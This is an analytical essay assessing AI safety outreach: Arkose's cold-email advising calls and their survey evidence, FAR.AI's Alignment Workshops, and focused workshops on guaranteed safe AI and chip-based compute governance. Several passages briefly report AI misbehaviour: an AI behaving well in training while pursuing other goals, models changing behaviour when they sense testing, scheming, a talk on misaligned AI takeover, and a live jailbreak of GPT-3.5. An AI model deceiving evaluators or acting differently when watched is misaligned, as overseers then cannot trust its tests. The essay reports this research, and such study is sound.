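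Neither extreme is likely. People who found the call a waste of time had little reason to fill in a form about it, while people who enjoyed it might have felt obliged to. This non-response bias almost certainly makes the 78% too high. Some of the busiest professors may have found the call useful and still not answered, which would make the figure too low, but this effect is probably weaker. If people who skipped the form were half as likely to have benefited as people who filled it in, the true share would be 59%.

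The figure stayed between 77% and 79% each time Arkose published it, from the middle to the end of 2024. It could still have been biased by a similar amount each time, since about half of the people skipped the form throughout, if they were always less satisfied than those who filled it in.

The size of the acceleration is more informative than the headline figure. Arkose published a breakdown after 161 calls, when 86 people had answered. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the percentages in that breakdown.

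| Answer after the first call | People | Share of the 86 answers | Share of all 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 53 | 61.6% | 33% |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 12 | 13.9% | 7% |
| Significant change of path | 3 | 3.5% | 2% |
| No acceleration reported | 18 | 21% | 11% |
| Did not answer | 75 | | 47% |

Most people who reported a benefit reported a small one. Using the midpoint of each range, I estimate that the 53 people gained about 80 months combined and the 12 people gained about 90, which is more than half of the measurable total. If people who did not answer gained nothing, the average gain was about one month per person who had a call, excluding the three who changed path.

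The three people who reported a significant change of path are the most interesting in the table, because they come closest to what outreach is meant to achieve. Their number didn't grow as more people answered. *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)*, an Arkose job advertisement from the autumn of 2024, gives 3% of 99 answers, again three people. The application later that year gives three out of 115. None of the 29 people who answered between the first count and the third reported such a change. At the earlier rate one would expect about one, so this may well be chance, but the 3.5% was already out of date by the end of the year.

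Another problem is that the 78% is a forecast. According to both the mid-2024 update and the autumn advertisement, the form asked people immediately after the call how much they thought it *would* change their involvement in AI safety, before they had had time to do anything. Arkose's later summaries put this in the past tense, saying the call "accelerated" people's involvement. People tend to overestimate what they will do in forecasts like this. In Gates's 2022 interviews, none of the people who had seemed interested in alignment research reported a new action when Gates wrote to them months later.

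"Involvement" is also a broad term. A professor who started a project two months early and an engineer who subscribed to a newsletter two months early could both have ticked the same box. The question also required everyone to estimate what they would have done without the call. That is fairly easy for someone who was already planning a move into AI safety, but much harder for someone who first heard of the subject twenty minutes earlier and might otherwise never have got involved.

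The people who praised Arkose by name on its home page were mostly of the first kind. Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, felt better prepared for an already planned career change. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had already noticed that his research vision resembled that of the alignment community, and wanted help with its culture and its funders. He had a few calls, while only 4% of those advised had more than one, and he described the later impact as immense. These are good results, but Arkose chose the testimonials, and most of them have little to do with its main bet, which was on people who knew nothing about AI safety until it emailed them.

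### Whether the caller mattered

The change of director at Arkose gave some evidence on whether Gates's approach would work for anyone else. Gates made 153 of the calls, and Brook made 81 between late June 2024 and the application at the end of the year. These add up to 234, but Arkose gives a total of 223. The extra 11 could be repeat calls to the same people.

Of the people who had spoken to Brook and answered the form, 76% reported an acceleration, compared with 79% for Gates. Only 38 people answered about Brook, so the difference is about one person. Brook had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had worked at several small AI safety organisations. She was calling people from lower down the ranking, which if anything should have lowered her percentage.

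This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the programme, though both figures are forecasts by the people who chose to answer. Gates reviewed some of Brook's calls and was enthusiastic but, as a founder, was hardly neutral. But the three changes of path nearly all date from Gates's time, because Brook had made only a few calls when Arkose first counted these changes.

### Six months later

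Arkose sent a second, short form six months after the call. This was a better test because people could by then report what they had done. In late 2024 it had 12 replies. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done new research they would not otherwise have done.

If the three new research projects were any good, they are worth more than many forecasts. Three projects from 12 respondents is a rate of one in four, but the real rate is hard to know. Gates had made 153 calls by late June, so probably a hundred or more people had passed the six-month mark when Arkose applied. Either very few of them answered or the staff had not asked them all. If the 12 were the people with the most to report, the real rate could be closer to three in a hundred.

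Gates's two-question email to the 2022 interviewees had a 95% reply rate. Arkose and its funders might have learned more from an equally short email to all 311 people it had calls with than from all the forms it collected afterward.

Arkose published graphs of the six-month answers in its 2025 appeal and again when it closed, and wrote that people took a variety of concrete actions. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes and published research, the staff replied that they were being cautious about privacy and could not easily share specific successes. They had also left part of their impact analysis out of the appeal, and offered summaries of "particularly high or low impact calls" to people who wrote to them.

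Privacy is a fair reason not to describe individual cases. A professor who took a call in confidence may not want colleagues to read about it, and with so few cases, even an anonymous description could identify someone. But the staff could have published the number of papers and hires they knew of without naming anybody. Without those numbers, outsiders can see that some people acted but can't tell how much of what they did was AI safety research.

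### The risk of a poor first contact

Hobbhahn thought that an academic who takes one conversation about AI safety seriously is less likely to see the field as alarmist in the next one, even with someone else. Presumably, a clumsy caller can also make later conversations harder for other people.

Arkose's staff turned down rapid growth partly because they did not want AI safety to look junior or inexpert to experienced people. They planned to hire another caller only if they were particularly excited about a candidate. They admitted that some people had found their calls "actively unhelpful", but believed such cases were rare and offered to share examples on request.

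Unwanted emails are a separate risk. A single one does little harm, since researchers with public addresses get many, but Arkose must have sent at least 7,800 to get its 179 calls. If one recipient in a hundred came away thinking worse of the field, that would be 78 people, compared with about 126 who reported a benefit from a call. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, and is probably too high for a polite invitation from a non-profit. The calls reached far fewer people, all of whom had agreed to talk, but a bad call leaves a stronger impression than a bad email.

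The surveys are almost useless for judging whether the outreach put people off the subject of AI risk. Someone annoyed by an email never saw the feedback form, and someone annoyed by a call was among the least likely to fill it in. Of the 86 early respondents, 18 reported no acceleration, but that doesn't mean the call made them dislike the subject.

The risk does not look like a strong reason against these calls. Arkose's callers offered help, did not ask people to abandon their research, and had tailored advice for professors. Academics have also become less suspicious of the subject. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A professor whose students ask for safety projects is less likely to be offended by an email about safety.

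### Costs and closure

In late 2024 Arkose was spending about $25,000 a month, and it estimated the total cost at around $1,000 per call. Its past costs were higher. If Arkose spent all of the $683,000 grant and a later $10,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it spent about $2,200 for each of the 311 people, and about $5,500 for each person known to have reported an acceleration. Some of that money went on setting up the organisation and on its website, which other people also used.

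Whether $2,200 was expensive depends almost entirely on what "involvement" meant. It was a bargain if it brought forward a professor's safety research by a month, along with some of their students' work, but not if it brought forward only a month of occasional reading.

On 8 May 2025 Arkose announced that it might have to close within weeks. It needed at least $200,000, which, together with its remaining money, would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. That is about $250 to $670 of new money per call.

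Those numbers look optimistic. Arkose had been holding about 200 calls a year, so even 300 would have been a 50% increase. In the earlier application, the staff thought they could reach 800 only by hiring a dedicated caller, and about 450 by freeing more of Brook's time. They would also have needed many more people to email. Getting 60% of 800 calls from email, at the recent response rate of 1.7%, would have taken about 28,000 emails in the year, or more than 500 a week, even if everyone who responded went on to have a call. At the old pace of 200 calls a year, the new money alone would have come to $1,000 per call.

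A commenter suggested posting the appeal on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly and get their money back if a project misses its minimum. Arkose did, and one person there was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total came close. It evidently did not. On 23 June, less than seven weeks after the appeal, Arkose announced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that it was closing.

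Over the previous year Arkose had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and several minor ones. In its May appeal, it said several of them had called it close to their bar for funding, but not quite there. In June it wrote that it had received very little feedback, and often none. Both accounts can be true, because an applicant learns almost nothing about what to fix from hearing that it was close. With little money left, the staff preferred to stop rather than guess at a redesign that funders might like.

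They guessed that the rejection was due to the risk of putting senior people off, though they expected that several factors contributed. Commenters on the closing post were sympathetic. One called Arkose promising and neglected. Another knew of no other organisation in its niche and thought the data suggested it was doing a good job. This commenter accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but regretted having so little insight into this one.

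Arkose had suggested other possible reasons in its 2024 application, which listed ways it might fail. One was that the approach could be too hard even when done well, since Arkose was expecting a lot from a single call with someone who had spent years on another subject. Another was that AI safety might not be short of researchers. Many of the jobs and grants that Arkose recommended were already very competitive. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but that few of them have what employers want and that senior posts are especially hard to fill. If so, the field is short of the kind of people Arkose was looking for. Professors also don't need a new job to do the research, though they usually need a grant.

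The thin evidence on results seems as likely an explanation as any of these. After a year of calls, Arkose could show funders a high score on a form that half of people didn't fill in, and 12 replies about what happened next. Funders could reasonably have found a university fellowship or a research grant easier to justify. They may also have seen the private analysis and been unimpressed, or had better uses for the money. It is a pity, because for a fraction of the $200,000 someone could have followed up all 311 people properly and found out whether the idea was worth funding again.

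Arkose left its lists and database online, expecting to update them less often, and Brook offered to talk to anyone considering a similar project. Nobody seems to have started one by December 2026, at least not one that combines cold emails to conference authors with a personal call. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours still talk to people who apply to them. Gates had moved to FAR.AI, which invites researchers to meet one another, a year before Arkose closed.

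## FAR.AI's invitation-only Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops bring together between 80 and about 300 researchers for a day or two of short talks and conversation. An Arkose call gave a professor 37 minutes with one adviser, while a workshop guest hears about AI safety from dozens of people, some of whom may have written papers the guest already admires. The guest can also raise the same doubt with several of them on the same day.

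The Future of Life Institute had tried closed meetings years earlier. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and people worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It kept journalists out, so participants could speak freely about a subject that many of their colleagues thought silly. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research, so researchers who left Puerto Rico interested could apply for funding. By the summer the institute had chosen 37 projects to fund.

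Two years later, more than a hundred people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. They drafted principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Both meetings ended with a public document that people who had not attended could sign. The Alignment Workshops don't produce joint statements. Their organisers hope participants will do different or better research afterwards, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

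### How a workshop works

FAR.AI chooses every participant. Researchers who want to attend fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, where they describe their research and preferably link to their Google Scholar profile. They also say whether they currently do AI safety research, what most holds them back from doing more, and which questions they hope to make progress on. FAR.AI tells them not to expect a reply.

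Selection can be strict. One participant in the 2026 London workshop had come through ERA:AI, a safety fellowship in Cambridge, England, that accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), the participant estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, and knew of about four who got in, which implies that about 27 applied. Professors probably have better odds, since the organisers want established researchers and many early-career people would like to come.

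Professors who have never taken an interest in alignment won't look for this form, so FAR.AI has to approach them itself. It does not seem to have published how many guests it approached and how many applied, so it is hard to tell how well the workshops reach people who weren't already interested.

The timing of most workshops helps attract researchers who are merely curious. Five of the eight took place just before or alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, when thousands of machine learning researchers were already travelling to the same city. A professor going to ICLR in Singapore could attend by arriving a day early. The workshops in San Francisco, Santa Cruz and London did not coincide with a nearby conference of this kind, so anyone from further away had to make a special trip.

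The programme consists mostly of talks, with a few longer slots and many lightning talks of five or ten minutes. In Singapore, FAR.AI fitted more than 40 presentations into one day, including twenty lightning talks and office hours, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Listeners can find out from a five-minute talk who works on what and whom to look for at lunch, though it is too short to teach them a method.

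The organisers leave time for attendees to talk to each other. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes a programme that included breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations. In London, participants arranged meetings through an app that listed everyone present. The newcomer from ERA:AI received invitations before the workshop began and had three or four scheduled conversations a day, as well as unplanned ones over coffee and meals.

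Under the press rules in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything people said at the venue was off the record unless they explicitly agreed otherwise, and journalists had to wear badges. Speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. FAR.AI later publishes recordings of many talks, but outsiders don't hear the private conversations. This privacy means a professor can say over lunch that the whole subject sounds far-fetched without being quoted in the press, and a company scientist can be a little franker than in a published paper.

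FAR.AI has also held open events around some workshops. In New Orleans in December 2023, 149 people attended the workshop and more than 500 came to an evening social (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). The Vienna workshop of July 2024 had a social for about 250 people, and the next day nearly 100 came to an informal "unconference" with 18 more lightning talks (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). Socials are an easy way to meet researchers who would not give up a whole day for alignment, though an hour's conversation is also much easier to forget than a day of talks.

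### San Francisco, February 2023

The first workshop took place on 27 and 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University organised it, and 80 machine learning researchers attended.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the opening talk, *Opening Remarks*. He said the workshop was meant to expose mainstream machine learning researchers to ideas in alignment, and that he hoped to make AGI safety a mainstream subject in their field. He was a good choice because, unlike nearly all senders of cold emails, he was hard to dismiss as someone who did not understand neural networks. He had helped build the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012.

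Sutskever described the distance between alignment and machine learning as an accident of history. Alignment began with people who asked what would happen if an AI could do science and engineering, regardless of the limits of existing computers. Machine learning researchers had worked for decades with computers too slow for neural networks to do much, so they learned to prize small advances and distrust grand predictions. Sutskever thought this attitude was right in the 1990s and out of date by the late 2010s. He recommended a book by Arthur C. Clarke about experts who, through a "failure of imagination", had confidently ruled out atomic energy and spaceflight shortly before both were achieved.

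This was a tactful way to address sceptics, since it gave them a respectable reason for having doubted. But it is a weak argument that AGI is near, because experts have also doubted plenty of things that never happened, and Clarke's examples don't include those.

Sutskever's argument that alignment is hard was better, and he built it up from systems his audience knew:

- A speech recogniser learns from recordings that people have transcribed. Its developers understand the data, so they have little reason to worry about what it learns.
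- A language model learns from a vast amount of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it picks up. Such models make things up, and that month Microsoft's Bing chatbot had startled its makers with an erratic personality known as Sydney.
- A system that learns by trial and error can be creative. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, found new ways to play a game that people had studied for thousands of years. A system that pursued goals in the real world with the same creativity might find solutions that nobody wanted or could understand.
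- A programming AI might write 100,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could easily check.
- A very capable AI might behave well in training while wanting something else. Sutskever compared it to someone who becomes a doctor but would rather be a YouTuber.

Sutskever made his most speculative claim last. Gates's interviews had started at a more speculative point, with a hypothetical AI chief executive. Sutskever's order suits readers like those in Gates and Burns's survey, who disliked speculation.

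People already in the field gave the other main talks, according to the session list in *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. Paul Christiano explained how misaligned AI could take over. Ajeya Cotra discussed why a model's awareness of its situation makes its safety hard to measure. Jacob Steinhardt spoke about aligning very large models.

Many of the 19 lightning talks went to people from outside it, and some of them raised objections. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Google argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If he is right, a very capable AI is more likely to fail by acting incoherently than by consistently pursuing one wrong goal, as is commonly feared. Incoherent failures could still be dangerous, but they call for different research. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, urged people to concentrate on the medium term. Been Kim, who studies interpretability at Google,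 spoke on setbacks in alignment and what lies beyond it. The audience interrupted and argued throughout both days.

Others presented their own work. Ellie Pavlick compared the concepts inside neural networks with human ones, Percy Liang discussed standards for evaluating language models, and Jason Wei talked about abilities that appear only in larger models. Arkose's callers similarly looked for overlap between a professor's research and AI safety. Inviting someone to speak may work better, because the speaker has to find the connection and defend it in front of colleagues.

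*New Orleans Alignment Workshop* lists sessions by eight of the 25 people who had spoken in San Francisco ten months earlier, including Barak, Kim and Sohl-Dickstein. They evidently thought the meetings were worth their time, though a sceptic could think so without being persuaded.

Any guest who changed their mind that spring might have done so for a reason other than the workshop. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, said in his New Orleans talk, *AGI Safety*, that he had sensed "a bit of hesitation" in San Francisco about taking AGI seriously. Two weeks after the workshop, OpenAI released GPT-4, which surprised Gleave himself.

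### How the series grew

After the San Francisco workshop, attendance stayed between 129 and about 160 for two years. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports 160 attendees in Santa Cruz. The San Diego workshop then drew more than 300 people, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and is still the largest. The two workshops in 2026 were smaller. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 attendees, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200.

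| Workshop | Dates | Attendance | Nearby conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | none |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | none |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | over 200 | none |
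| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | nearly 200 | ICML |

These figures add up to almost 1,400 attendances, more than four times the number of people who had a call with Arkose. Many people came to several meetings, and FAR.AI counted them each time, so it has reached fewer individuals than this total.

After moving to FAR.AI, Gates led the Vienna and Santa Cruz workshops with Lindsay Murachver, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024).

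Early in 2026, FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* listed a ninth workshop, in the San Francisco Bay Area, for "Winter 2026". FAR.AI's page on the series, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, lists nothing after Seoul, so the plan may have slipped into 2027 or been dropped.

### From outreach to a meeting of the field

Sutskever wanted to bring outsiders in, but the stated purpose had already shifted by the New Orleans meeting. Richard Ngo, who opened that meeting, wanted to connect different approaches to AI risk and focus on concrete research directions. Tan describes the meeting's central focus as uniting the alignment community, a goal that mostly concerns people already in that community.

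The New Orleans programme still had plenty for newcomers. Gleave's talk began with the difference between people misusing AI and an AI that disregards its instructions. He also described how a colleague had beaten KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The program failed to detect that an opponent was surrounding a ring of its stones, and lost the whole group. The example suits a machine learning audience well because it involves a real system that people had assumed was reliable. The speakers included Sanjeev Arora and Elad Hazan, who were known mainly for machine learning theory.

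Two years later in San Diego, most of the main speakers had jobs in AI safety, at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who as a PhD student had waited beside a poster for academics to ask him about AI safety. He now worked at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. The second day included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, which is much more useful to a professor who has decided to apply for a grant than to one who doubts that the problem exists. In *Past Events*, FAR.AI calls the series the leading event for alignment research.

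The subject of the talks had changed too. In 2023 Sutskever had asked how anyone would check an enormous program written by an AI. In San Diego, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described a model that reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code. Cotra had worried about models that understand their situation, and Hobbhahn reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in one model to 20.6% in experimental ones. In Seoul, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented a test in which the more likely models thought it was that someone was watching, the more they changed their behaviour.

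A sceptical professor who attends now can therefore look at measurements, while a guest in 2023 had only examples like the doctor who wanted to be a YouTuber. This probably makes the later workshops more persuasive to scientists. They are also harder to follow, since listeners need to know why anyone would monitor a model before they can follow a talk on how often a monitoring method fails.

The workshops continued to include critics, but they now objected to how people do safety research, whereas Sohl-Dickstein and Barak had questioned which dangers deserved attention. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini, who studies inputs designed to make AI systems fail, warned that a decade of work and thousands of papers on defending against such inputs had achieved very little. He asked alignment researchers to choose their problems more carefully. In London, Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford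 compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to the 1970s studies of language in apes, and argued that circular methods may make its findings misleading.

The speaker lists alone don't prove that FAR.AI stopped inviting outsiders. Even a workshop for beginners needs expert speakers, and the main speakers in San Francisco were also nearly all insiders. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave recounts that his opening remarks in San Diego addressed both newcomers and people who had been in the community from the start (Gleave, 2025). FAR.AI doesn't publish a full list of attendees, so the share of newcomers in the audience is unknown.

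Some people who were insiders in the field by 2025 had been guests in 2023. Roger Grosse, a professor in Toronto, gave a lightning talk at the San Francisco workshop. By the San Diego workshop, he also worked at Anthropic and sat on the committee that planned the programme. Zico Kolter also gave a lightning talk in San Francisco, and in New Orleans he tricked GPT-3.5 live on stage into explaining how to hotwire a car. Successful outreach could explain careers like these, but so could a field growing quickly for other reasons. Kolter had studied attacks on machine learning systems for years before he was invited to an Alignment Workshop.

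The series did reach new outsiders in Asia. A professor from KAIST in South Korea and one from Fudan University in Shanghai planned the Seoul programme, and the speakers included researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Alibaba. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, and acknowledged how hard it is to check that a model follows all of it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that Chinese models accounted for about 75% of downloads among the platform's twenty most popular authors. Researchers in China therefore influence the safety of models that people use worldwide. Arkose's calls had reached few people in Asia, and the one-day Seoul workshop almost certainly reached more.

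On balance, the series changed from an introduction for outsiders to mainly a working meeting for people in the field, with some outreach. FAR.AI may be doing more of the introductory work through other events. Together with a local group, it announced an invitation-only workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for September 2026, to introduce promising safety research to professors, postdocs and PhD students from Harvard, MIT and other universities. *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* invited applications from anyone interested. FAR.AI also runs workshops for specialists on single research questions.

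The change was reasonable. In early 2023 few prominent machine learning researchers had spent two days on alignment, so there was a lot to gain from a general introduction. By the end of 2025 most researchers had heard the basic argument many times, and alignment researchers had far more results to compare. However, a curious professor from an unrelated field may now feel out of place at the workshops.

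### What the workshops achieved

No attendee survey or outcome study seems to be public for any of the eight workshops, though there are some testimonials and a few personal accounts. Arkose, by contrast, published survey answers that outsiders could debate.

Tan wrote that the New Orleans meeting "served as a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", citing the attendees' seniority and positive feedback. Busy people spent two days there, so the subject had clearly gained some respect. But they accepted the invitation before the workshop could influence them, so their attendance is better evidence of what they already thought than of what the workshop changed.

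FAR.AI publishes three testimonials, all from people who had helped with the series. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Yoshua Bengio, were already familiar with AI safety by then. Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, called the workshop her "go-to event in alignment". She had spoken at two workshops and helped plan one. Bengio, who had given the keynote at three, praised FAR.AI's conferences in general.

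Brad Knox, of the University of Texas at Austin, called the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he had attended. He had also praised Arkose. Knox spoke in New Orleans in December 2023, the month Arkose began its calls, and later helped plan the Vienna programme. Both organisations can fairly claim to have helped him, so a combined total of the people they influenced could count him twice.

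The ERA:AI fellow's account is more informative because it describes the conversations. The fellow was developing ways to test whether a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model removes it or only stops the model from revealing it. At the workshop, the fellow asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activity while it processes a particular input instead of examining its weights directly. Some defended the usual approach. The most useful reply came from others, who asked what exactly the fellow was trying to find out.

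Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and gave feedback as if reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher suggested a possible collaboration. Arkose's introductions to its advisers did not always lead to a conversation. At a workshop, by contrast, the specialist is in the same room, so an introduction can happen within minutes.

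This is one good experience, from someone who had left industry for AI safety before the workshop. It suggests the format can improve the work of people who have recently joined the field. A professor with a full research group and no plans to change topic is in a very different position, and nobody seems to have published an equally detailed account from someone in that position.

FAR.AI is well placed to find out more, because its form already records who does safety research and many applicants link to their publications. A year after each workshop, someone could count how many of the guests who had reported doing no safety research had since published some. The same count for similar applicants who narrowly missed an invitation would give a rough estimate of how many guests would have done so anyway. The comparison would be imperfect, because FAR.AI invites the people it expects to benefit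 most, but polite answers from guests would not skew it, and guests would not have to fill in another form.

### What a workshop costs

Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave FAR.AI $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. That is about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, though the workshop may have had other funding too. Arkose spent roughly twice as much per person it called, whereas workshop guests got two days. But if only a third of the guests were new to AI safety, the grant comes to about $3,350 per newcomer.

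In April 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI another $1.8 million over two years for events, outreach and related programmes, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. FAR.AI held five Alignment Workshops in those two years, with at least 939 participants in total. If the whole grant had gone to the workshops, it would have provided about $1,900 per participant. The actual amount must be lower because the grant also had to pay for other work, though other donors may have contributed to the workshops too.

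The workshops also take up the guests' time. In New Orleans, 149 people attended for two days each, which adds up to almost 300 working days, more than a year of one researcher's time. Two days is not much for a professor who would otherwise never have looked at AI safety, but most of the people who now attend already work on safety and would have spent those days on their own research.

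## Small workshops built around one research question

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also hold closed workshops where specialists work on a particular problem. The organisers usually choose a technical question first and then invite people whose skills fit it. They often want the group to produce something written, such as a paper, a research agenda or a joint statement. Alignment Workshops are broader, with dozens of talks among which the organisers hope each guest will find something useful.

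Starting with a research question avoids two of the steps at which outreach loses people. Organizers might invite a professor of hardware security to discuss whether a chip can keep an accurate record of its own use while its owner is trying to tamper with it. The professor can be curious about that question without having to work out what computer chips have to do with AI safety or believe that AI could cause human extinction.

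### Guaranteed Safe AI, April 2024

FAR.AI held a workshop in Berkeley, California, on 19 April 2024 for leading AI scientists who, according to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, "had independently converged" on similar approaches to safety. The workshop was meant to set out what those approaches had in common, and it led to a position paper arguing for a research direction.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers only see a sample of what it might do. They want developers to provide numerical guarantees, as engineers do for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Their proposal has three parts:

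- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

One of the paper's examples is a company that makes DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system accepts an order only if the risk is below a set limit. Nobody has such a world model, and the paper acknowledges that all three parts are hard to build.

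The paper came out in May, within weeks of the workshop, with 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It may be less of a quick success than it looks, because the seven research agendas it gives as central examples all predate the workshop, some by several years. Eight of the 17 authors had written or co-written those agendas.

Four of the authors credited a different meeting, the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley in November 2023. They thanked the hosts of the summit, where they had realised how similar their agendas were, and called this "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation.

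FAR.AI's contribution was mostly to follow this up. Ben Goldhaber, who worked there, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that he and Nora Ammann had learned of the overlap from David Dalrymple and others. They then used a series of workshops to advance the paper, hoping that a clear account of the shared framework would attract more researchers. Busy scientists often discover a common interest at a conference but never write about it, so the paper might well not exist without this work. The workshops probably had much less effect on what its best-known authors believed.

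The nine co-authors who had not written any of the seven agendas are more relevant to outreach. Two were Goldhaber and Ammann, but the others included established academics such as Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Clark Barrett of Stanford. Drawing any of them further into AI safety would be a real gain, but nobody seems to have published an account of whether the paper did so. Barrett at least stayed involved, and spoke at a follow-up summit in San Francisco in March 2025. GSAIS's *Guaranteed Safe AI Summit* lists nine speakers, seven of whom had co-written the paper.

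A related online seminar series had about 230 subscribers by December 2024 (Lummis, 2024, *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*). The series began in April, before the paper appeared, so the paper can't be the only reason for its audience.

### Compute governance, August 2024

On 15 August 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) held a workshop on compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the chips and computing power it needs. The workshop had 20 attendees, 14 of them professors who specialised in the security of computing hardware. The group discussed possible technical research on the governance and security of AI chips. In its review of the year, CAIS said it was writing a white paper on the findings and aimed to publish it early in 2025 (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

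The white paper almost certainly appeared a few months late, in May 2025, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). That report draws on an August 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy, which matches the CAIS meeting in date and subject.

The report covers four things that chips might do: prove facts about a training run, show how many chips are connected, report their location, or stop working without a valid licence. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This could show that a company has not passed its chips on to a country under US export controls.

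This is difficult because the owner may want to cheat and can take the chip apart. Existing secure components were not built for that threat. The report suggests an enclosure whose physical properties generate an encryption key, so that anyone who cuts it open loses the key. A more drastic option is a layer of nanothermite that burns the chip when tampering is detected.

The organisers had found people with the right skills. Vincent Immler, who co-wrote the report, had also co-written a 2018 paper on an enclosure of this kind. Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek, two other co-authors, had helped show in 2019 that an attacker could work out a neural network's design from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of them had to move far from their existing work, so the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found should be small for them.

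Some people at the workshop already knew the idea. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had published a report on "on-chip governance" seven months earlier (CNAS, 2024). Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the workshop report, had already led a RAND report on similar mechanisms. His co-author James Petrie had also been working on the idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which proposed adding such mechanisms to AI chips, is dated eight days after the workshop, so Petrie and his colleagues must have done most of the work beforehand.

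The workshop probably brought in the professors. Six of the report's ten authors appear to be hardware security academics, so fewer than half of the 14 professors co-authored it. Even for those six, co-authorship is modest evidence that their research agendas changed. A professor could have contributed a few pages on tampering and gone back to other work. Their papers since 2024 would show whether their research changed.

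The report also discusses reasons for caution and compares its proposals with the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s. The chip had a back door that let officials listen to calls, and it failed because of privacy concerns and technical weaknesses. A pitch meant only to recruit people would probably have left this out. Specialists are more likely to take a proposal seriously if they can publish their doubts alongside it.

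### Verifying AI development, May 2026

FAR.AI and CAIS took up a broader version of this subject at their workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. They held it alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The workshop kept to one subject but drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without seeing its weights (the numbers it learns in training), which companies keep secret.

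*Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* divides this into 18 technical questions. One that received a lot of attention was how to prove which version of a model is running. An independent safety test is of little use if the company can later swap in a modified model without anyone noticing.

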